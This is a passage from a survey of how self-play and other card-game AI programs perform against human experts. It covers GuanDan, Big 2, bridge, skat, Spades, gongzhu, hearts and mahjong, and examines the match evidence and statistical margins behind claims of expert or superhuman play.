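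GuanZero won 75% to 77% of rounds against an agent that the researchers built with DouZero's method, and 81% to 82% against the winner of a GuanDan programming competition. DanZero had won 90% of full games against what appears to be the same competition winner. A small advantage in each round grows over a full game, so GuanZero's result may well be the stronger one.

Yanggong and colleagues cite a successor called DanZero+ and another GuanDan agent from 2024, both of which build on DouZero's method. They report no tests of GuanZero against human players, although they estimate that at least 130 million people in China enjoy GuanDan.

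### Big 2

Big 2 has four players with 13 cards each, and nobody has a partner. When one player runs out of cards, each of the others loses a point for every card they still hold, and the winner collects all these points.

Charlesworth (2018), in *Application of Self-Play Reinforcement Learning to a Four-Player Game of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent by PPO self-play for about three million games, which took two days on one computer. Seven people played a total of 664 games, each against three copies of the agent. They lost an average of 0.96 points per game (standard error 0.38). The 95% interval is a loss of 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the agent was probably better than this group as a whole.

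The human players won 22.4% of the games, close to the 25% expected from equal players, and the difference could be due to chance. They lost points mainly because they were more often left with many cards. Charlesworth suggests that the agent was better at recognising a hopeless hand and getting rid of as many cards as it could.

The overall result also depends heavily on one person, who lost 4.62 points per game over 50 games. Without that player, the average loss falls to 0.66 points per game, with a standard error of about 0.40, and is no longer statistically significant, although leaving out the worst player favours the humans. The most successful player gained 1.89 points per game over 55 games, but this could easily be luck.

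Charlesworth describes the participants as "enthusiastic amateurs" and says none could be considered an expert, but calls the agent's play "super-human" in the paper's conclusion. The results support only the abstract's more modest claim that the agent outperforms amateurs.

Patwa's 2026 comparison of training methods tested agents only against other programs. The best agent won 43.5% of its games against three copies of the program with hand-written rules, 65% against three players that always made the weakest legal play, and 90% against three that played at random. Another agent, trained only against the program with hand-written rules, won just 37.8% of its games against that program. Self-play may have helped the best agent by exposing it to a wider range of situations.

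Patwa didn't test any of these agents against Charlesworth's, so there is no direct way to tell whether Big 2 agents have improved since 2018.

### How long a match against experts would take

Newer dou dizhu programs have repeatedly beaten older ones, and self-play agents for GuanDan have beaten programs with hand-written rules, but there is little evidence from matches against identified experts in any of the three games. For dou dizhu, at least, the length of such a match shouldn't be a major obstacle. The standard error of 0.015 over 10,000 duplicate deals implies that the average result of a deal played in both roles has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If results against people vary as much, a match would need about 440 duplicate deals, or 880 games, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.2 points per game. Detecting an advantage half as large would take about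 1,760 deals.

A dou dizhu match would need far fewer deals than the tens of thousands of hands that poker matches often need, even with corrections for luck. Two teams of experts could play the same deals in separate rooms, one as landlord and the other as peasants. A full test should also include bidding, which would make the scores vary more and the match longer.

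## How do they compare with experts at bridge, skat and other trick-taking games?

Nobody has yet shown that a program can consistently beat top players at the full game of bridge. The best skat programs play about as well as experts, but they rely on search and records of human games instead of self-play. ScrofaZero, which learned gongzhu entirely by self-play, reportedly beats expert players, but gongzhu has no bidding, unlike bridge and skat.

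### Bidding and card play in bridge

A bridge deal starts with an auction. Each bid names a number from one to seven and either a trump suit, which beats the other suits, or no trumps. The bidder's side promises to win six more tricks than the number, so "four spades" means winning ten of the 13 tricks with spades as trumps. Each bid must be higher than the last, and the final bid becomes the contract. One player from the side that won the auction, the declarer, plays their own cards and the dummy's, while the other two players defend.

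Accurate bidding matters because the scores jump at certain levels. A side that bids four spades and wins ten tricks may score 420 points. With the same ten tricks, it would score only 170 if it had bid three spades, and it would lose 100 if it had bid six. In team matches, the difference between two tables' scores on the same cards converts to International Match Points (IMPs). Scoring 420 is worth 6 IMPs if the other table scores 170, and 11 if the other table loses 100.

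Bids are also the partners' only legal way to describe their hands before play begins. Some bids have natural meanings, such as bidding spades to show spades, but others are conventions. For example, after a partner opens with one no trump, many players bid two clubs to ask whether the partner has four hearts or four spades, regardless of how many clubs they hold.

In bridge, card play suits determinised search, despite the problem of strategy fusion, because the dummy is face up and every trick reveals more cards. During the auction, a player sees only 13 cards, and the rules allow about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ different auctions. The value of a bid also depends on how the partner will interpret it. Determinised search doesn't help with this because it treats all hands as visible, and partners who could see each other's cards would not need to share information through bids.

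*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024) states that programs have reached human level in card play but that bidding is harder.

### NooK and the eight world champions

The best-known test of a bridge program against champions covered only card play. In March 2022, the French company NukkAI held a two-day event in Paris with its program NooK and eight world champions. *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* (Brogan) reports that the champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, always as declarer against two robot opponents. NooK then played against the same robots, and the organisers compared the results.

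Brogan reports that NooK won by a "substantial margin", and press reports at the time said it was ahead in 67 of the 80 sets. If each set had been a coin flip, NooK would have been ahead in at least 67 only about once in three billion events, so luck is not a serious explanation.

NooK, which isn't a pure self-play agent, combines deep learning with probabilistic logic programming and a form of Monte Carlo search, according to *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022). Logic programs reason with explicit rules, and probabilistic ones attach a probability to each rule. A rule might be that a defender who leads a queen usually holds the jack as well. NooK's type of program can learn such rules from examples, and people can read them afterwards. Brogan contrasts this with systems that become strong by playing billions of games and can't explain their choices.

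The test left out much of the game. Nobody bid, and neither NooK nor the champions had to defend, which requires two partners to work out each other's cards from the cards they play. The robots had won many computer competitions but were much weaker than champions. NooK and the champions never played each other, so the event compared how well each could exploit the same two robots.

Noam Brown, who co-created the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, objected that the program hadn't beaten human champions at bridge. He pointed out that it didn't bid, which he called the hardest part, and that a fixed robot is a much easier opponent than people who adapt. "Bridge remains an unsolved challenge for A.I.," he wrote. NukkAI doesn't seem to have published a reply, though Brogan reports that its next step was to apply the same approach to bidding.

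Brown's objection is right about the headlines, but the narrower result still has some value. The champions faced the same robots as NooK, so the comparison was fair in that respect, and experts pride themselves on declarer play. But it would have been less fair if NooK had practised against these robots beforehand, and neither Brogan nor Vanian addresses this. The event is good evidence that NooK was better than champions at declarer play against robots, but it shows little about the full game.

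### Learned bidding against WBridge5

Researchers usually test bridge bidding systems against WBridge5, a program that won the computer world championship six times between 2005 and 2018. The table comes from Kita and colleagues and lists five learned systems, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it. A board is one deal.

| System | Lead over WBridge5 (IMPs per board) | Standard error | Boards |
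|---|---|---|---|
| Rong (2019) | 0.25 | not given | 64 |
| Gong (2019) | 0.41 | 0.27 | 64 |
| Tian (2020) | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Lockhart (2020) | 0.85 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Kita (2024) | 1.24 | 0.19 | 1,000 |

A lead of 1.24 IMPs per board would add up to about 40 IMPs over a 32-board match, a heavy defeat for WBridge5. Rong's and Gong's leads are much less certain. Kita and colleagues' standard error implies that the result of a single board varies by about 6 IMPs, which would give a standard error of about 0.75 over 64 boards, so either lead could be luck. Even the improvement from Lockhart's system to Kita's is only just large enough to rule out luck.

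Kita and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate WBridge5 on a million boards, on which WBridge5 used a simple public bidding system instead of its own. The network then improved by self-play with PPO against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. To save time, they skipped the card play during training. A solver had already calculated how many tricks each side would win if everyone could see all four hands, and the network's reward was the score for its contract with that many tricks.

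Choosing opponents from earlier versions helped prevent the loops that can occur in self-play. When the network trained only against its latest version, some later versions struggled against earlier ones. With a mixture of opponents, later versions consistently beat their predecessors.

Without the imitation stage, the network never beat WBridge5, even after twice as many training steps and with a learning rate better suited to training without imitation. This conflicts with the results for Gong's system, which reportedly beat WBridge5 after learning from self-play alone. Kita and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result despite extensive attempts, and they leave the disagreement unresolved.

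A plausible reason why starting from scratch is hard is that both partners must learn a convention before it helps them. Suppose a player would benefit from bidding two clubs to ask about the partner's hearts and spades. The bid is useless until the partner has learned to answer it, and the partner has no reason to learn the answer until someone uses the bid. A network that has already imitated a working system starts with both the bids and the answers for many such conventions and can improve them gradually.

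WBridge5 is also an imperfect benchmark. Kita and colleagues question how competitive it still is, since several systems now beat it clearly. They also raise a fairness problem, because the learned systems, unlike WBridge5, trained on results from the solver. They knew of no program that had consistently beaten top human players, and a large lead over WBridge5 doesn't show how a system would do against such players.

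### Full bridge matches against experts

The most useful full-game results are old and come from search-based programs. In 2005 and 2006, the Dutch magazine *IMP* described matches between Jack, then the leading bridge program, and seven of the best Dutch pairs. Jack beat three of the pairs but lost overall by 359 IMPs to 385 over 196 boards, a deficit of only 0.13 IMPs per board. If the results varied as much as in Kita and colleagues' test, the margin of error would be about 0.84 IMPs per board, so Jack could have been slightly better than these pairs or clearly worse.

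Phillip Martin, an expert player, got a very different result. Starting in 2009, he played against Jack for four years and compared his scores with Jack's on the same cards. He won every contest by a large margin. One reason may be that he had far longer than the Dutch pairs to learn the program's weaknesses.

There seems to be no published full-game match from 2025 or 2026 between a bridge program and top experts. The main obstacle is that tournament rules require partners to explain the meaning of their bids to their opponents, which a network that has developed its own meanings by self-play can't easily do. The number of deals should be less of a problem. If results have a standard deviation of 6 IMPs per board, a match of about 280 boards would have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of one IMP per board, and top players could complete that in about a week.

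### Kermit and the skat champions

In skat, Germany's national card game, each of three players receives ten cards, and two more cards, the skat, stay face down. The highest bidder becomes the declarer and plays alone against the other two. The declarer may pick up the skat and discard two cards, then chooses the type of game, such as which suit is trumps. In most games, the declarer needs 61 of the 120 card points to win. Players bid before they know who their partner will be, so skat depends much less than bridge on agreed bidding conventions.

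Skat players usually add up their scores over a series of 36 games. The declarer gains the value of the game plus 50 points for a win, and loses twice the value plus 50 points for a defeat. With three players, each defender also gets 40 points when the declarer loses. *Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player* (Long, 2011) notes that clubs consider an average of 950 or more points per series strong.

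Long's program, Kermit, chooses its cards by determinised search. It bids using tables, built from millions of games played by people, that estimate the declarer's chance of winning. During the auction, Kermit considers each of the 231 pairs of cards that could be in the skat, each of the 66 possible discards and six types of game. It keeps bidding if its estimated chance of winning is at least 60%.

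Kermit also uses the bids to guess who holds which cards. It gives each possible deal a weight according to the formula

P(deal | bid) ∝ P(deal) × Πᵢ P(featureᵢ | bid) / P(featureᵢ).

A feature is a simple property of a hand, such as its number of aces, and Π means that Kermit multiplies the ratios for all the features. Suppose players have three or more aces in 10% of all hands but in 30% of the hands on which they bid high. After a high bid, Kermit triples the weight of every deal in which the bidder has three or more aces. The formula assumes that the features are independent, which isn't quite true but makes the calculation fast. In 1,600 test games with the same cards and contracts, Kermit averaged 996 points per series with these inferences and 779 without them.

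Long compared Kermit with Ron Link and Eric Luz, members of the Canadian team that won the world championships in 2006 and 2008. They played on an online server run by Long's research group. Zoot is a copy of Kermit that bids more aggressively. The scores are averages per 36 games, and the margins are calculated assuming that the two players' scores vary independently.

| Program | Expert | Hands | Program's score | Expert's score | Difference (95% margin) |
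|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kermit | Ron Link | 408 | 876 | 898 | −22 (277) |
| Kermit | Eric Luz | about 2,300 | 836 | 739 | +97 (118) |
| Zoot | Ron Link | 213 | 927 | 604 | +323 (385) |
| Zoot | Eric Luz | about 2,700 | 918 | 860 | +58 (105) |

The programs were ahead in three of the four comparisons, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out luck. The games against Luz are the most informative. Kermit could be anywhere from slightly worse than Luz to well over 200 points per series better, which supports Long's conclusion that it plays at expert level but doesn't show that it is superhuman.

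The server's rules didn't obviously favour the programs. People could choose whom to play with and look up the cards already played, which took away the computer's advantage of perfect memory. By June 2011, Kermit had played more than 354,000 games there, averaging 937 points per series, and Long saw no sign that regular players had learned to exploit it. Rainer Gößl, a strong German player, averaged 1,238 points against the best commercial program he tested, which averaged 767. But in 49 games with Kermit and two other programs, he averaged 751 and Kermit 1,218, although that is too few games to prove much.

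### Later skat programs and the server record

Stefan Edelkamp, a computer scientist in Prague, has developed a newer series of skat programs. *Knowledge-Based Paranoia Search in Trick-Taking* (Edelkamp, 2021) describes one that looks for a card that wins against every possible layout of the hidden cards. This "paranoid" search avoids strategy fusion because it requires a single plan to work for all layouts. When no such card exists, the program tries other searches and then hand-written expert rules.

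On a public server, the program's copies won 1,342 games and lost 248 over the last 100 series against people. Skat scoring counts wins and losses for the declarer, so these are probably the games in which a copy of the program was the declarer. Players usually become declarer only when they have good cards, so a high win rate doesn't by itself show that the program outplayed people. In the 50,000 human games that Edelkamp used for another test in the same paper, the declarer won 84.3% of the time, almost the same as the program's 84.4% on the server.

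The program's average of 977.5 points per series is more informative, and it is strong by Long's standard. It may understate the program's strength, because the server didn't store unfinished series and, as Edelkamp points out, people tend to give up when they are behind. Some of the program's best results are therefore missing from the average.

The server games were still not a proper match. In *On the Power of Refined Skat Selection*, Edelkamp (2021) considers them poorly suited to scientific conclusions because the programs kept changing, people could abandon series they were losing, and there was no accepted rating of the players' skill.

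### Why replaying human games is not a match

Edelkamp has therefore relied mainly on replays, in which copies of the program play all three hands of a deal that people once played. Using the same cards removes some of the luck from the comparison. A solver also works out whether the declarer would win if everyone could see all the cards. The accuracy of a set of games is the share in which the real result matches the solver's.

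*Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games* (Edelkamp, 2025) uses 83,844 human games for its main test. An earlier version of the program had reached an accuracy of 84.5% on these games, compared with 76.7% for the people who originally played them. At first sight, this suggests that the program plays much better than they did.

But the comparison seems unfair to the people. The program chose its own bids and contracts in this test, so the solver apparently evaluated those contracts rather than the ones people had played. *On the Power of Refined Skat Selection* contains a better comparison on an almost identical set of 83,848 games, in which the program had to use the contracts and discards that people had chosen. The program's large lead disappeared when both played the same contracts, with the published counts implying an accuracy of 82.6% for the people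 and 81.1% for the program.

Accuracy also isn't the same as winning, because a game that the declarer wins but the solver rates as lost counts as a mismatch. In the test with human contracts, the program won 86.5% of the games as declarer and the people won 83.6%. This doesn't prove that the program was the better declarer, because it played against copies of itself, which may have defended worse than the people had. Edelkamp acknowledges that a strong result for the declarer may reflect weak opponents.

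A replay doesn't test how the program would cope with people's bids and discards, or with people adapting to its habits, as they could in a real match. The collection also leaves out deals on which everyone passed, so it doesn't cover some of the difficult decisions about whether to bid.

In the closest thing to a match, which Edelkamp first reported in 2022, a skat program beat a top human player over ten series of 36 games. Judging by the spread in Long's results, the margin of error for a match of this length is about 300 points per series, so only a very large lead would rule out luck. Edelkamp conceded that top players might still have an edge.

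### How much skat programs owe to people

None of these skat programs shows what self-play can do on its own. Kermit combines search with tables from human games, and Edelkamp's programs use both and add expert rules. Gößl, who had tested Kermit, shared his knowledge of skat with Edelkamp.

*Outer-Learning Framework* uses self-play to supplement human games. The program's original tables estimate the chance of winning from more than 200 million human games. Edelkamp had copies of the program play another 30 million games against each other and added the results to the tables. Accuracy on the replayed games rose only from 84.5% to 84.78%. Copies with the extra data scored about 3% to 6% more points than copies without it when they played each other. When Edelkamp used tables from only 22 million self-play games, accuracy fell to 83.76%, so he concluded that the program still needs human games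 to play at its best.

The paper describes the contest between people and computers in bridge and skat as still open, and argues that neural networks have had little effect in these games so far. One reason it gives is that players bid and discard long before the result is known, so a learning program has trouble telling which early decision won or lost the game.

The newest program relies even more openly on human knowledge. *Inner-Learning* (Edelkamp, 2026) turns the program's methods for guessing hidden cards into 139 readable rules. One rule is that a defender who discards a ten on a trick they can't win doesn't have the ace of that suit, because they would have discarded the ace first. With these rules, the program's win rate rose from 84.65% to 85.84%. All the players in this test were copies of the program, so the improvement doesn't show how the program would do against experts.

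### Spades

Spades resembles a simpler form of bridge. Two partnerships play, spades are always trumps, and each player bids once to say how many tricks they expect to win. A player can also bid "nil", gaining 100 points if they win no tricks and losing 100 if they win any.

Cohensius, Meir and colleagues built a bidding agent in *Bidding in Spades* (2019) that focuses on whether to bid nil. It first uses simulated deals and simple rules to estimate how safe a hand is for nil. It then corrects the estimate using the other players' earlier bids and a statistical model based on about two million rounds from a mobile app. If the chance of success is p, a nil bid is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) points on average. The agent normally bids nil when this exceeds 25 points, which requires a chance of more than 62.5%.

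The agent played more than 400,000 test rounds in the app in October 2019. Two copies played against a human partnered with a third copy, so the sides differed by only one player. The pair of agents won 56% of the games. The agent succeeded in 68.8% of its nil bids, compared with 63.2% for people.

Better bidding explains only a small part of this advantage. An older bidding program won 54% of its games in the same app with the same hand-written card-play program. With a weaker card-play program, it won only about half. The result may also understate the agent's advantage, because the app recorded only completed games and people often quit when they were losing badly.

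Cohensius and colleagues tested their agent with recreational players and claim only that it plays better than the average one. The agent learned from recorded games and hand-written rules, so it isn't an example of self-play either.

### Gongzhu and ScrofaZero

Gongzhu is a Chinese relative of hearts. It has no bidding, and players try to avoid taking certain cards. The queen of spades is worth −100 points and the hearts total −200, but the jack of diamonds is worth 100. A player who collects every heart gains 200 points instead of losing them.

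*ScrofaZero* (Shi, Li and Sun, 2021) trained a neural network to play the game by self-play, without human games or advice. Training used the same kind of search as chess and Go programs, with all the cards visible. Showing the cards made training faster and more stable, but the researchers accepted that it might make the agent worse at bluffing.

In a real game, ScrofaZero has to guess the hidden cards. Random guesses might miss an important possibility, so it groups the possible deals by who holds the key cards, such as the queen of spades, and samples from every group. It gives more weight to deals that make the other players' earlier choices likely. It then runs a determinised search on the sampled deals, so strategy fusion can still lead to mistakes.

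A simplified version of ScrofaZero beat the strongest of three programs based on human experience by an average of 60 points per game. Shi and colleagues also report that ScrofaZero defeated expert-level players on their own website, Gongzhu Online. If those players were as strong as described, self-play can reach expert level in a trick-taking game, though a match against players with known titles would be stronger evidence. Success at gongzhu may not carry over to bridge, because gongzhu doesn't require an agent to develop a bidding language with a partner.

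## How do results change from beginners to advanced players?

No published study of a competitive card game seems to report an agent's results separately against beginners, intermediate players and advanced ones. The best evidence on skill comes from mahjong, where an online ladder ranks hundreds of thousands of people. Smaller studies of hearts, Moska and Jaipur compare agents with people whose strength is mostly unknown.

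### Sorting opponents by skill

The closest study in a card game involves cooperation. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) paired a Hanabi agent with people at four self-described skill levels. Less skilled players did better with the agent than with human experts, but experts did better with other experts than with the agent. The agent learned partly from records of human games, so the result is weak evidence of how a pure self-play agent would do, even as a partner.

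A study of Generals.io, an online strategy game in which most of the map is hidden, is closer to how card-game agents should be tested. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games, but only 69.6% of those against people rated 100 or higher. It won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and 32 of 50 against another top player. The overall win rate overstates how well the agent did against strong opponents, though it still won most of those games.

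Researchers can sort players by self-description, rating or title, but each can mislead. People who describe themselves as advanced may only be comparing themselves with their friends. A rating depends on who else plays on the site, which is why DeepNash's high ranking on a declining Stratego site was weak evidence. A rating based on few games can also reflect a lucky streak. Titles are harder to get by luck, but they can be old. Chris Ferguson won the World Series of Poker main event almost two decades before he played Pluribus.

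### How luck hides differences in skill

Suppose a beginner at a two-player card game makes four errors per game, each costing one point on average. A better player makes only two, and so gains two points per game on the beginner. Luck in the cards also moves the difference between their scores, with a standard deviation of σ points. If this luck follows a normal distribution, a player who makes e errors beats the beginner with probability

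P(win) = Φ((4 − e) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares a game with a lot of luck (σ = 10) to one with little (σ = 2).

| Errors per game | Wins against the beginner, lucky game | Wins against the beginner, less lucky game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 84% |
| 1 | 62% | 93% |
| 0 | 66% | 98% |

In the lucky game, halving errors raises the win rate only to 58%, and even a perfect player loses about a third of the time. In the less lucky game, an agent could win 58% of games by making 3.6 errors instead of 4. A 58% win rate against beginners could therefore come from a good agent in a lucky game or a poor agent in a less lucky one.

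Good players are also hard to tell apart by their results against beginners. In the lucky game, a player who makes one error does only four percentage points better than one who makes two. Each would need to play about 2,500 games against beginners for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Scores can be more informative than win counts. In Charlesworth's Big 2 test, the seven amateurs won almost their fair share of games, but six of them lost points overall.

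Narrow wins can also come from equilibrium play, which, as Milec, Kubíček and Lisý note, tends to beat weak opponents only slightly.

The agent that does best against weak opponents may not be the best against strong ones. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares agents that trained at the card game Exploding Kittens against a pool of other agents. Adding fixed outside opponents to the pool lowered an agent's rank against the other trained agents but made it the best against every outside opponent tested. The top-ranked agent was different under each of three reasonable ranking methods.

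Krappe (2026), in *Applying AlphaZero Algorithm to an Imperfect Information Card Game*, tried to measure how much hidden cards limit an agent in a small two-player trick-taking game. The agent achieved 73% of the maximum possible learning. Krappe attributes the remaining 27% to the hidden cards (20%), which lowered the agent's win rate by about five percentage points, and to incomplete learning (7%). However, the agent used determinised search, so some of that 20% may come from strategy fusion, and a better search might recover it. Krappe didn't test the agent against people.

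The most direct way to interpret an agent's narrow win is to have strong human players face the same opponents. If they also win only 58% of their games, the agent may be as good as they are. Mahjong's largest ladder allows such a comparison.

### Tenhou's ladder

Tenhou is a Japanese site for riichi, a four-player form of mahjong. A round usually ends when someone completes a hand, which normally means four sets and a pair. A game typically lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and the players' total points determine their final ranking.

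*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Microsoft's mahjong program, reports that Tenhou has more than 350,000 active users. Players start as rookies, then climb from 9 kyu to 1 kyu and from 1 dan to 10 dan. The strongest use the phoenix room, which is open only to people ranked 7 dan or higher. Programs can go no higher than the room below, which accepts players from 4 dan. Li and colleagues call this the "expert room", while Dwango Media Village, which developed the rival program NAGA, describes it as "upper-intermediate".

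NAGA learned from records of human games. It joined Tenhou on 22 October 2018 and reached this room as a 4-dan player a week later. Its progress after that was much slower. According to TechNode's *Tencent's Mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023), NAGA needed 26,598 games to reach 10 dan.

A player's record rank is the highest they have ever reached. More than 100 people had reached 10 dan by the time of the Suphx study, and Li and colleagues point out that their true strength could vary widely. They prefer Tenhou's stable rank, which for the expert room is

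stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / fourth places − 2.

This is the dan level at which a player's gains and losses of ranking points would balance. A player loses 90 points for finishing fourth at 4 dan and 180 at 10 dan, so stronger players have to finish fourth less often to keep their rank. The formula fits these penalties if first place earns 75 points and second place 30. Li and colleagues list 50 and 20 instead, which are probably the rewards for a shorter form of the game.

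A player who finishes in each place equally often has a stable rank of 5. If 8% of their fourth places were third places instead, their stable rank would rise to about 5.6.

### How Suphx learned

Suphx isn't a pure self-play agent, because its five neural networks first learned to imitate top human players on Tenhou. The networks decide what to discard, whether to claim another player's tile for various kinds of set, and whether to declare "riichi", a commitment made when one tile away from winning. A hand-written rule decides whether to claim a win. The discard network trained on 15 million decisions and then matched the human choice 76.7% of the time on new examples.

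Only the discard network then improved through self-play, over about 2.5 million games for the version that played on Tenhou. Li and colleagues used two techniques to help it learn:

- **Predicting the final result.** The points from a single round can be misleading, because a player with a big lead may sensibly let someone else win a small hand. Another network, trained on human games, predicts the final reward after each round. Suphx learns from the change in this prediction. If losing a cheap round makes first place more secure, the round counts as a success.
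- **Hiding the tiles gradually.** Li and colleagues estimate that a player faces more than 10⁴⁸ possible hidden situations on average, which makes it hard to tell good decisions from luck. During training, Suphx first saw every tile, including those in other players' hands. The researchers then gradually removed this information until it saw only what a real player would see.

Each technique improved the agent in tests over a million games against a weaker version that had only imitated people.

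Li and colleagues also developed a way for Suphx to adjust its play to each starting hand. It simulates 100,000 ways the round might go, with different tiles for the other players, and retrains its policy on the results. In a test on several hundred hands, the adjusted version won 66% of the time against the original. But the adjustment took too long for Tenhou's time limits, so Suphx did not use it in its games against people.

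### Suphx and LuckyJ against top players

Suphx played 5,760 games in the expert room. Li and colleagues compared it with two earlier programs, Bakuuchi and NAGA, neither of which used reinforcement learning at the time. They also compared it with people who had reached 10 dan, counting only the games they played in the same room after reaching that rank. Few of these people had played enough games there to be measured individually, so the researchers combined their results.

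| Player | Games | Record rank | Stable rank | First place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 9 dan | 6.59 | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| NAGA | 9,649 | 8 dan | 6.64 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| Top humans, combined | 8,031 | 10 dan | 7.46 | 28.0% | 20.5% |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 10 dan | 8.74 | 29.3% | 18.7% |

Luck greatly narrows the gap in results between stronger and weaker players. Players who had reached 10 dan finished first only 28% of the time in a room open to 4-dan players, compared with the 25% expected if all four players were equal. Suphx finished fourth about two fewer times per 100 games than the top humans, which accounts for most of its lead in stable rank.

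The lead is still probably real. It is 1.28 dan, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 dan, calculated from the finishing places by treating the games as independent. Such precision takes a long time. 大神 (2025), in *麻雀プレイヤーの効率的な実力推定*, a University of Tokyo thesis on measuring mahjong skill more efficiently, notes that Suphx's games took four months.

The comparison supports the claim that Suphx plays at expert level, but it measures how well Suphx and the top humans each did against players in the expert room, not against each other. The top humans usually played in the phoenix room, which rewards first and second place differently, so their habits may not have suited the expert room's scoring. Combining their results also hides any individual who was better than Suphx. Li and colleagues' claim that Suphx outperforms "most top human players" is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't establish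 that it is superhuman.

Tencent's program LuckyJ may be stronger than Suphx. Citing the company's July 2023 announcement, TechNode reports that LuckyJ reached 10 dan after 1,321 games and had a stable rank of 10.68, compared with about 7.4 for top human players. If the stable rank comes from those 1,321 games, its margin of error is probably about two dan. LuckyJ's lead over the top humans is larger than that, but its lead over Suphx could be due to luck. TechNode doesn't describe how LuckyJ learned, so its report doesn't show that self-play produced these results.

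LuckyJ also beat six professionals at Guobiao, a Chinese form of mahjong, at invitational tournaments. TechNode doesn't give the number of games or the scores, so the result is hard to interpret in a game with so much luck. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) reports that another program, JueJong, beat a human champion at a two-player version of Guobiao in 2022, and describes the four-player game as still unsolved.

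### Hearts

The clearest case of an agent losing to ordinary players is in hearts. In *Learning to play an imperfect information card game using reinforcement learning*, Demirdöver, Baykal and Alpaslan (2022) tested their agent against users of a mobile app, but they don't report the users' skill.

In hearts, each heart a player takes adds one penalty point and the queen of spades adds 13. But a player who takes all 26 points "shoots the moon", scoring zero while everyone else gets 26. The researchers trained separate neural networks to avoid points, to shoot the moon and to stop others from doing so. Other networks chose among these styles.

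Each test had 1,000 games in which one person played against three copies of the agent. An equal player would win 25%.

| Version of the test | Human wins | Wins per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting the moon not allowed | 21.7% | 26.1% |
| Allowed, but agents can't attempt it | about 43% | 19% |
| Agents can attempt it | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Agents can also try to stop it | 32.0% | 22.7% |

The margin of error for the human win rate is about three percentage points, so the agents were probably better than these users at the simplified game and clearly worse at the full one. The results support the description of the agents in the paper's introduction as better than the average human player, but only when shooting the moon isn't allowed. The paper's later claim that the agents can "compete with human players" is fairer.

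The agents did much better against other programs. One copy won 32% of its games against three players that used an older search method, even with shooting the moon allowed. Human users won close to half of their games against the same three programs, so beating them was weak evidence that the agent could beat people.

### Moska and Jaipur

Moska is a four-player Finnish shedding game in which the last player holding cards loses. In *Man vs machine*, Vahteristo (2023) asked people to rate themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced before playing online, or to play anonymously. Only seven people took part, and Vahteristo reports their 260 games together, so the study does not provide the comparison by skill level that is also missing elsewhere. Self-described advanced players played 85% of the games.

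The human players lost 29.8% of the games, compared with the 25% expected if they were as good as the agent. The 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 35%, so they may have been as good. As in the GuanDan test, the true uncertainty is larger because so few people took part. Vahteristo writes that the agent can "reliably outplay even advanced human players". That claim is too strong, because the result is on the edge of statistical significance and the players rated their own skill.

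The agent lost 0.05% of its games against three programs that played randomly and 14.25% against three copies of the best hand-written program. These programs also helped to train it. The first network learned from a million games between hand-written and random players, and the second from another million that included the first network. The agent therefore didn't learn from scratch, although Vahteristo didn't use records of human games.

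Jaipur is a two-player trading game with 25,499 possible actions. In *AI for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Cutajar (2025) trained several agents by having two policies compete, then had the agents play 1,000 games against each other. Cutajar describes their scores in the abstract as "comparable to those achieved by humans".

Similar scores don't show that the agents would beat those people, because a player's score depends on the opponent. Two weak players who leave valuable cards for each other might both score well. The abstract doesn't identify the people or their skill level, so the comparison can't show that the agents play at expert level.

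Letting the Jaipur agents see more of the hidden information made little difference. Cutajar suggests they had found strong strategies without it. They may instead have been unable to use the extra information, like the gin rummy agents.

### Mistakes that matter against strong players

The hearts agents were poor at recognising what people were trying to do. When one agent learned to stop others from shooting the moon, its agent opponents succeeded 61 times instead of 111. Against people, the same training reduced the success rate by only about 10%. Demirdöver and colleagues explain that the network that decides when to intervene had learned only from games between agents. People probably prepare to shoot the moon differently from agents, so the network missed the signs.

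People were also better than the older search programs at stopping the agents from shooting the moon. The agents succeeded in 30% of their attempts against people, compared with 52% against the programs.

In mahjong, some of the clearest mistakes come from focusing on the current round instead of the whole game. Li and colleagues show an early version of Suphx with a large lead in the last round. It discards a dangerous tile to try to win the round, although it has far more to lose than to gain. Training on the predicted final result of the game corrected this.

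In another example, Suphx is in fourth place in the last round and needs a hand worth more than 12,000 points to move up. Without adjusting to its starting hand, it goes for an easier win that would leave it fourth, a mistake the Tenhou version could still make. The version that adjusts takes a bigger risk and escapes last place.

Li and colleagues also point out that Suphx's training gives too much credit for winning a round with lucky starting tiles. They suggest adjusting for the difficulty of each hand, and adjusting again as players discard tiles and reveal more information.

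Suphx is strong in defence. It discarded the tile that completed an opponent's winning hand in 10.1% of rounds, compared with 11.4% for NAGA and 12.2% for Bakuuchi. All three won about 23% of rounds, so Suphx's advantage over the other programs came mostly from losing less.

Strong human players and strong programs agree on most decisions. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares 153,244 decisions by phoenix-room players with the choices of Mortal, a mahjong program trained by reinforcement learning. The players chose Mortal's top-ranked action 81.1% of the time and one of its top two 94.7% of the time. The remaining disagreements aren't necessarily human errors, because Mortal can be wrong too.

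Vahteristo's Moska agent considers only the position immediately after each possible move. Vahteristo expects that searching further ahead would improve it most. The seven participants reported no consistent weakness, but such a small group may have missed one that a dedicated expert would find.

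## Do they reach the top in Hearthstone, Magic and other collectible card games?

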